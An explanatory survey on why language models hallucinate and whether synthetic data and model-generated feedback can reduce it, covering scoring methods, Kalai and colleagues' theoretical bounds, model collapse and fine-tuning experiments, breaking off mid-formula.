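# Whether synthetic data and model-generated feedback can reduce hallucination in language models

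## What is a hallucination, and how is it counted?

A language model is a program that writes fluent text, whether true or not, by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source the model had to work from. Developers want to train models not to hallucinate, but paying people to check answers is slow and expensive, so many use material that models produce. One kind is synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. The other is model-generated feedback, which consists of scores, preferences or corrections from a model that are used as a training signal.

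"Reducing hallucination" can mean giving a model facts it lacks or teaching it not to assert things it does not know. A training method may do well at one and badly at the other. Several common measures do not distinguish between them, so what an experiment can show depends on how hallucinations are counted.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Few people know this date, so the model's not knowing it is unremarkable. Its failure was giving a date when the instructions allowed it not to answer.

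### Closed-book answers and answers from a source

The birthday question is an example of closed-book answering, in which the model has no documents to consult and must rely on what it learned in training. In a source-based task, such as summarising a report, the prompt contains the text to rely on, and a hallucination is a claim that this text does not support, whether or not the claim is true. If a summary of a company's annual report correctly names the chief executive but the report never does, the name counts as a hallucination. Errors that a faithful summary repeats from a mistaken newspaper article do not count, because the article supports them.

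The difference matters for model-generated feedback. A model grading a summary can compare it with the source line by line, but the same model grading a closed-book answer about a birthday must rely on its memory unless it is given a reference answer or a document.

An older pair of terms divides hallucinations slightly differently. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations intrinsic if they contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic if they contradict the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, though the word was in the question. The added chief executive's name fits neither term well, since it contradicts nothing.

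Some test designers measure the settings separately. The FACTS suite (Google DeepMind, 2025) has separate tests for grounding (answering from a supplied text), parametric knowledge (closed-book answering), search and images. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the parametric one, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

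### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model. At each position in an enormous body of text, the training algorithm raises the probability that the model assigns to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. The model learns most of what it can recall about the world at this stage, as a by-product of getting better at prediction. The procedure does not label which sentences are true, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none.

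Base models tend to have a useful property called calibration, which means that their confidence matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots showing that the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They add that later training can make a model less calibrated.

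That later training, or post-training, turns a base model into an assistant. Three methods recur in the research on hallucination:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train on them much as in pretraining. The examples shape what an answer looks like, including whether it ever contains the words "I don't know".
- Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with a restraint that keeps the model near its starting point.
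- In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

The grader may be a person, a program that compares the answer with a reference, or another model.

Synthetic data or feedback can enter at any of these points. A model may write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Researchers call this distillation if the writer is a stronger model, and self-training if it is the model being trained, usually after some selection among its outputs. A model may also pick the better answer in a pair or score answers in reinforcement learning. In these last two cases, the trained model learns whatever the grading model rewards.

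### Scoring long answers

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of statements. The crudest way to count hallucinations is to call the whole answer an error if any part of it is false, as Kalai and colleagues do in their formal framework. They concede that for open-ended text it would be natural to measure the degree of hallucination by counting errors.

Most research on long answers counts hallucinations by scoring atomic claims, which are single checkable statements. The best-known version is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies. A model splits the answer into atomic claims. For each claim, the system fetches passages from a trusted collection such as Wikipedia, and a grader decides whether they support the claim. The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision.

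An answer about an imaginary chemist might read, "She was born in Graz in 1921, studied chemistry in Vienna and won a state prize in 1958." This makes five claims: the birthplace, the birth year, the subject, the place of study and the prize. If the reference documents support all but the prize, factual precision is 4/5, or 80%.

This score has two weaknesses. It treats a true claim as false if the documents don't mention it. More important for training, precision doesn't measure how much the answer tells the reader. A model can raise its score by leaving out doubtful claims, and a one-line biography with a single supported fact scores 100%.

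In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed SAFE, which checks claims with web searches, and tried to address this problem by pairing it with a measure that also rewards coverage. The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported claims a reader would want. Coverage is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. With K = 10, the chemist's biography has precision 0.8 and coverage 0.4, for a score of 0.53. The one-fact biography has precision 1 and coverage 0.1, for a score of 0.18. Choosing K means judging how long a good answer should be, and a different K can change which model scores higher. VeriScore, also from 2024, addresses a different problem by extracting only claims that a document could confirm or refute, which leaves out opinions and advice.

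### Scoring short answers

A question with one short answer is easier to grade because the response is right, wrong or an abstention. There are still several ways to turn those grades into an error figure.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy is 50%, and its wrong-answer rate over all questions is 30%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a third measure in its closed-book test, AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not right. Here, 30 wrong answers and 20 abstentions give a rate of 30/50, or 60%.

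The table shows how some changes affect this model. In the second row, it has learned ten facts that it previously abstained on. In the third, it has gained no knowledge but withholds 25 of its least certain answers, 5 of which would have been right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 30% | 60% |
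| Learns ten facts | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| Withholds shaky answers | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45% | 10% | 18% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the model answers more questions correctly and asserts no more falsehoods than before, yet its hallucination rate rises by fifteen points because there are fewer questions it fails to answer correctly. A model that answers 90 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, but doesn't measure how often that happens. In the last row, a model that never answers anything gets a perfect score on both error measures, so either measure needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

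### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues observe formally that abstaining is never the best response to this binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They compare models to students who bluff on an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers.

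They also looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Most leaderboards would therefore wrongly rank a model that always guesses above one that has the same knowledge but signals its uncertainty.

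The paper infers from this that leaderboards help hallucination persist, since developers tune their models to do well on them. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it, so that part of the argument is only plausible. Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing even without a leaderboard. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, an abstention never gets a higher reward than a guess, and training makes a guess more likely whenever it happens to be right.

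The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to announce the price. Each question comes with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying through by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling the pt terms leaves p > t. So answering is better exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds the announced threshold.

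With t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it loses 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula yields 3.) Setting t = 0 removes the penalty and restores ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Some exams for people have also penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

The rule reverses the order of the models in the table. With no penalty, the original model beats its more cautious version by 50 points to 45. At t = 0.5 the cautious version leads by 35 to 20, and at t = 0.75 by 15 to −40. At t = 0.9 the cautious version scores −45, which is worse than if it had answered nothing, so it should withhold even more answers.

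Earlier research on hallucination already used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold, and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt this practice because they think specialised hallucination tests have too little influence beside them. Without a stated threshold, no single policy is best, because a medical service and a pub quiz call for different levels of caution. With one, a single model can in principle do well at every level by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds.

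They acknowledge that the scheme has limits. It penalizes a date that is off by a day as much as a dangerous medical error, and it has no category for a hedged or partly correct reply. It also does not establish whether a model has a usable estimate of p.

### Current results on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this idea. The benchmark is designed to measure both a model's recall and its ability to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from authoritative sources. The headline score follows the threshold rule with t = 0.5, adding one point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and giving nothing for an abstention. It is reported on a scale from −100 to 100.

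Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the first results that November. Only three models scored above zero, and all the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. The most knowledgeable models scored lower because they guessed too often. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had hallucination rates more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model with a rate of 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the same version, 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page.

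A revised test followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and excludes those that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Partial answers are included in the total of responses that were not correct, but they are not counted as incorrect.

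The table below gives results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November 2026. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so any one of the three columns can be calculated from the other two. Entries marked ≈ or ≤ are calculated from the published figures and rankings, and rounding could shift them by a few points.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
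|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | ≈59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | ≤66% | ≤53% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | ≤48% | 4% | ≤46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the page, but it answers about 22 questions in 100 incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer than 5 in 100 incorrectly, but it also gets about 9 fewer right. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each model kept its answers unchanged, Fable would lead at thresholds below roughly t = 0.35 and Carbon would lead above that. Gemini 4 Argon has by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but it is not among the top three on net score, which implies that its accuracy is at most about 48%. Its hallucination rate is probably low partly because it declines questions that Fable answers correctly.

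On the earlier version of the test, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. This model has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Leading models are much larger, and Artificial Analysis had found that larger models tend to know more. By definition, a 1% rate means that 99% of the responses MiniCPM5-1B did not get right were abstentions or partial answers. The rate would be the same whether the model answered 2% of the questions correctly or 40%. A developer who wanted only a low rate could get one by training a model to decline almost every question.

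## Why do models invent facts, and why can their own text not supply the true ones?

Training a model to decline questions suppresses its false answers, which Kalai and colleagues trace to pretraining. They prove that a well-fitted base model must generate errors if it is bad at recognising valid text.

### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

To write someone's correct birthday, a model has to rank that date above 364 incorrect ones, so in effect it evaluates every candidate. Kalai and colleagues formalize this as a classification test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid statements from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A base model can classify the items without extra training because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. A statement counts as valid if its probability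 exceeds a fixed threshold, and as an error otherwise.

The main result links a model's performance on this test to the errors it makes when writing:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and the vertical bars give the number of items in a set. The other symbols are:

- err, the probability that the base model generates a statement in E.
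- err_iiv, the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model classifies wrongly when the threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ, a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output lies above the threshold and how often the training distribution does.

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The proof assumes error-free training text, but real training text contains errors, so actual error rates may well be higher than the bound.

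In the proof, a statement is "high" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "low" otherwise. The classifier errs when it accepts a false statement that is high or rejects a true one that is low. Because the statements it classifies are half true and half false, doubling err_iiv gives the share of false statements that are high plus the probability that a true statement is low.

Each high false statement makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so the model generates high errors at least as often as the first share. For the second part, the model generates low statements as often as they occur in the training distribution, to within δ. Few of these can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and the model gives each low one a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest are errors.

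Suppose a model has no information about birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of n people. Every claim gets a probability of 1/(365n), just below the threshold of 1/(364n), so the model classifies every claim as an error. Half the claims in the test are valid, so err_iiv is 1/2. No claim is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the bound, the error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the true rate of 364/365.

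### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model could escape the bound by having a large δ, but pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Pretraining minimises the loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. Suppose we multiplied the probability of every high statement by the same factor and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. A factor slightly below 1 would reduce the loss if the model generated high statements more often than they occurred in the training distribution, and a factor slightly above 1 would reduce it if the model generated them less often.

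Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss as the dial starts to turn. At a minimum of the loss, this slope is zero, so δ is zero too. The argument assumes the model is flexible enough to reproduce the dial's effect, which is a mild requirement for a large network.

A small δ is also a weak form of calibration. The model that had learned no birthdays had a δ of zero. If the training text is clean, a model that only repeats sentences from it never errs, but it is badly miscalibrated. Suppose that 20% of what people truthfully write is absent from the training text. All of this model's output is high, but only 80% of true text is, so δ is 20%. The model misclassifies the missing 20% of valid statements, which make up 10% of the test, so 2·err_iiv is also 20%. The two terms cancel, and the bound then allows an error rate of zero. However, the model gives new true sentences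 zero probability, which makes it useless for predicting text.

### Facts without a pattern

How well a base model does on Is-It-Valid depends on the kind of statement. It can learn spelling because the same rules recur in millions of sentences. Birthdays follow no such rules, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues model such facts as questions that each have one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others.

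The number of errors then depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share from the number of items that appear exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%.

The same reasoning gives the paper's best-known result. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The number of birthdays seen once indicates how many others the model has never seen. It won't necessarily get the once-seen birthdays wrong, since it may have memorised them. In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala stated the bound directly in terms of the fraction of valid data that the model has not seen.

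The formal theorem has correction terms that the 20% example leaves out. Let N be the number of training examples, sr the number of once-seen questions divided by N, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the amount of data. With sr, the once-seen rate, at 20% and δ at zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and 19% for a billion. A converse result shows that some calibrated model achieves an error rate close to sr, so calibration does not force a model to do much worse than that.

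Adam Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind it. One form of the 2023 bound guarantees nothing once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence by adding a regularity assumption about the statements' probabilities. They also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, though a weaker version allows these likelihoods to differ by up to a fixed factor. These assumptions suit birthdays better than birthplaces, which a model can partly infer from a name.

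In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of monofacts, which are facts that appear once in the training data (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025). They also deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This halved hallucination in some cases and had the largest effect where monofacts were common. The result fits the bound, because a larger δ (more miscalibration) lowers the minimum error rate. The extra weight went to statements already in the corpus, so errors fell without the model receiving any new facts.

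### Errors that the bound does not make inevitable

The bound applies to models with a small δ, which usually means base models. After pretraining, a developer can give up this form of calibration and teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, although tests that give no credit for abstaining discourage this.

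*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, therefore limits the claim of unavoidable errors to the initial stage of training. It attributes these errors to facts without repeated support in the data, not to recurring patterns such as grammar.

Avoiding errors can make a model's output less varied. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for broad classes of formal languages, a model that generalises beyond its training examples must either generate some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The question-and-answer database is an extreme case of the second outcome.

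Besides lacking facts, a model can make errors because its training text contains a popular misconception, which it repeats, or because it is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second cause with trigram models, which predict each word from only the previous two. If the pronoun came at the start of the sentence, such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", so it is wrong at least half the time when both occur equally often. More training text would not help, because the model cannot use the earlier pronoun.

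### Why a model's own text adds no missing facts

Suppose a developer has a model write a million short biographies and trains the next model on them. Any information the first model has about people's birthdays came from its training text. Unless another source is added, the biographies can contain no more of that information than the model retained.

Information theory has a theorem about chains like this, the data-processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to self-training. Let X be the truth that the developer cares about, Z₁ the current model, D the text it writes and Z₂ the model trained on that text. The chain is

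X → Z₁ → D → Z₂,

and the inequality gives

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁).

I(X; Z), the mutual information between X and Z, is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Specifying one of 365 equally likely dates takes about 8.5 bits. A model with no information about 200 people's birthdays therefore lacks about 1,700 bits, and it cannot recover them from its own writing. Sampling more answers does not help, because a list of all 365 dates includes a person's birthday but does not show which date it is.

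Outside information breaks the chain. If S is a signal that affects the training, such as a document, a reference answer or a person's correction, the limit becomes

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁) + I(X; S | Z₁).

The last term is the information S provides about the truth that the model doesn't already contain. S can provide this information by selecting text as well as by adding it. Suppose the model keeps guessing a stranger's birthday, and a program checks each guess against a birth register until one matches. With random guesses, this takes 365 attempts on average. The model wrote all of the matching sentence, but the register supplied the 8.5 bits of information needed to identify one day out of 365.

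Li and colleagues count software tests, proof checkers and "frozen" judges, which are grading models that stay fixed while the trained model changes, among external signals. They argue that a judge must be stable to remain useful. They report, without giving figures, that in work they describe as ongoing, a judge trained repeatedly on its own outputs accepted fewer and fewer answers until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers stayed the same.

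But stability alone does not satisfy the formula. A frozen copy of the model in training can prevent this kind of drift, but it starts with the same knowledge of birthdays, so it can add information only if the trained model has since lost some.

The inequality also does not rule out improvements that require no new information about the world. Some of these come from computation. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, reliably counts letters by spelling out the word, which is already in the question. Training a model on its own worked answers of this sort could reduce its counting errors without giving it any new facts. A model can also improve by learning when not to answer.

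### An example with 1,000 birthdays

Suppose a developer asks a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, 20 times each. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives those correctly every time. For each of the other 200, it gives a different random date each time. The developer can use these answers in different ways.

She might train the model to repeat its most frequent answer. This doesn't change the 800 known birthdays. For an unknown birthday, the most frequent answer is due to chance. Twenty random dates include a repeat about 41% of the time, and otherwise she has to pick one arbitrarily. About 200 errors remain, and the model now gives the same wrong date each time. Its scattered answers used to show which birthdays it did not know, so anyone who treats consistency as a sign of knowledge is now worse off.

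Alternatively, she could train it to say "I don't know" wherever no date makes up at least half of the 20 answers. Random guesses almost never agree that often, so the model learns to abstain on all 200 unknown birthdays. It stops making errors but has not learned any of the dates. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the disagreement between samples carries information about the model, not about anyone's birthday.

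Real models are more complicated than this one. A model that confuses someone with a famous namesake may give the same wrong date all 20 times, and this method would then reinforce the error.

Finally, she could train the model on true records. If a register covers 150 of the 200 people, the model can learn those 150 birthdays. It learns nothing about the other 50, because one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, and it will keep guessing those unless she also teaches it to abstain.

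| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| On its most frequent answers | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| To abstain where its answers disagree | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| On true records for 150 people | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| On the records, then to abstain | 950 | 0 | 50 |

The table leaves out occasional lucky guesses. In the last row, the developer needs the register for the 150 dates but can teach the model to abstain on the remaining 50 using only the model's own answers.

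### What happens over many rounds of self-training

The example covers one round of training and assumes that the model keeps the 800 birthdays it already knew. Over several rounds, it may lose some of them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term model collapse for the gradual decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. Early on, the models lose the tails of the original distribution, where the rare cases are. Later, their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

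Part of the loss comes from sampling. Suppose a model represents its training text perfectly and writes a million sentences to train its successor. A fact that appears on average in one sentence in a million has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If it's missing, the successor can't learn it from this text or pass it on. In the simplest mathematical case, where each generation copies its sample exactly, this process eventually leaves a single repeated output. Real networks add further errors because they can't represent every distribution and their training is imperfect. Facts that appear only once in the original text are especially likely to be lost.

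Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the test text better. With no original data after the first generation, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the decline was minor.

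They also print samples of the models' output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on generated text placed St Peter's Basilica "in Buenos Aires", and by the fifth generation the text was about translation into more than 100 languages. But the model trained on real text had already misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. Perplexity does not distinguish errors like these from unusual wording, so the experiment shows that prediction gets worse but not how much hallucination rises.

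### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that most earlier experiments discard the old data at every step, whereas on the internet new text accumulates alongside the old. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. In one condition, each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, and in the other, they added it to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

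Replacing the data made the models worse at predicting held-out stories over successive generations, while accumulating it kept prediction level or improved it. Having more training text explained only part of the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data but increased the amount of synthetic text to match. Performance also declined faster when they sampled the text at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words. Shumailov and colleagues had generated their text by searching for likely continuations, which may have sped up the loss of rare material in their experiment too.

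Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the contrast with a simple linear model. Each generation fits a line to noisy data that the previous line produced. If each round's data replace the old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is proportional to n. If the data accumulate, the new batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the data and adds error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays within about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow.

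In this analysis, accumulation limits the damage but never makes a later model better than the first. The researchers define avoiding collapse as keeping the error bounded, and a model can meet that standard and still get 200 birthdays wrong. Their image experiments were less reassuring than their text experiments, because even with accumulation, a model that generates faces slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the "original" stories in the text experiments.

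Later work has made the conditions more exact without settling how much original data is enough:

- *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model when synthetic data fully replace real data. It adds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.
- *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that 10% fresh data per round was too little in one experiment with diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. Errors accumulated and the output spread out instead of narrowing.
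- *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir, who find that even accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* is more pessimistic and describes collapse as highly sensitive to even minimal amounts of synthetic data. This need not contradict the claim about 1% real data. A small share of real data may stop errors from growing without limit, even though a little synthetic data still leaves a model worse than one trained on clean text. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states the common ground, which is that collapse is inevitable when training uses only synthetic data and that a sufficiently high proportion of real data keeps models stable.

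### Checking synthetic answers before training on them

Keeping old data preserves what a model knows. To improve on that knowledge, a developer can check synthetic answers and train only on those that pass. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested this on a linear algebra problem, calculating the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of a small matrix. A network trained on 200,000 solved examples got 20.2% of new problems right to within 1%.

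They then had the network produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. The network could often produce the right answer but often failed to pick it out. At least one candidate was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate that the network rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

A new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original number of examples, did worse than the network that had produced the answers. When the researchers used a perfect checker to discard wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

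The checker did not have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues summarise its quality as

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

where φ is the probability that it keeps a right answer and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. In their idealised theory, with unlimited data and answers of only two kinds, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers before checking is below p*. Above p*, it gets everything wrong. The change in the eigenvalue experiment was more gradual, and the new network overtook the old one at a p* of about 0.65. The checkers there kept every right answer, so φ was 1 and this corresponds to a ψ of about 0.54. A checker that let through half of the wrong answers could thus still be good enough.

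That is encouraging for tasks whose answers a program can check by calculation. A program can calculate an eigenvalue from the matrix in the question, but it cannot calculate a birthday from a person's name. To check birthdays, it needs a source such as a register, and it can confirm only the dates in that source.

In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of news articles with summaries by professionals. They used it to summarise all the articles, then trained a new copy on the summaries to which it had assigned the highest probability. The new model outperformed the original with no outside checker. They attribute the improvement to new information from the additional articles. This is consistent with the argument about closed loops, because the articles came from outside the loop even though the model wrote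 and selected the summaries.

Llama-3 was better at summarising, but selection by it worked about as well as random selection, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better checker. The experiment scored summaries by how many words they shared with human-written ones. A summary with an invented name can still score well, so the result is weak evidence about hallucination.

Later methods check synthetic data and accumulate it over successive rounds of training. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model generates new questions aimed at the current model's weaknesses, and a strong, verified labeller supplies the answers, including any new facts. Each round restarts from the same base model and trains it on all the verified data so far, so errors in one model's parameters do not carry over to the next.

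*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that such remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the text, or has reliable labels. A developer who collects training text from the web may meet none of these conditions, and may not even know which pages a model wrote.

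## When does training on synthetic text reduce hallucination, and when does it add to it?

In the example with 1,000 birthdays, the developer trained her model on true records for 150 people, and it learned those dates without any change to its other answers. Training a real model to state facts it hasn't learned can affect its other answers and make it hallucinate more, even if every training answer is correct. Synthetic text carries this risk whenever the model that generates it has learned facts that the model trained on it hasn't.

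### Learning to answer without knowing

In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on ChatGPT, described a pretrained model as a store of facts held with varying degrees of confidence. He argued that fine-tuning on a modest number of examples adds little to that store and mostly teaches the model a rule for turning what is stored into answers.

Suppose a training example asks for a chemist's birthday and gives the answer as 3 March. If the model has already learned the date, the example reinforces recalling it. If it hasn't, the easiest thing to learn from the example is to answer birthday questions with a confident date. An example that answers "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered trains it to say so even when it can answer. The right training answer therefore depends on what the particular model has already learned, and the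 person or model writing the examples usually can't tell.

Schulman applied this idea to the fine-tuning of small open models on ChatGPT's output, which was popular at the time. ChatGPT knew many facts that the small models lacked, so he expected this fine-tuning to teach them to make things up. He thought reinforcement learning could do better, because penalties for wrong answers let the model learn how confident it should be before it answers.

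### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested a version of this conjecture, citing Schulman as one of its sources, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

The researchers first tested which questions the model could already answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as HighlyKnown if all ten of the most likely answers were right, MaybeKnown if only some of the ten were, WeaklyKnown if the only right answers were among the random samples, and Unknown if none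 of the 170 was right. In the whole collection, 36% of the facts were Unknown and 24% were HighlyKnown.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, always paired with correct answers. They trained the model on each set in two ways. One run stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. The other continued for 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about different facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

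The model picked up Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones, and the Unknown ones had done almost no harm: deleting them from the training set left accuracy nearly the same. The harm came later, as the model memorised them. A simple formula describes the relationship well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

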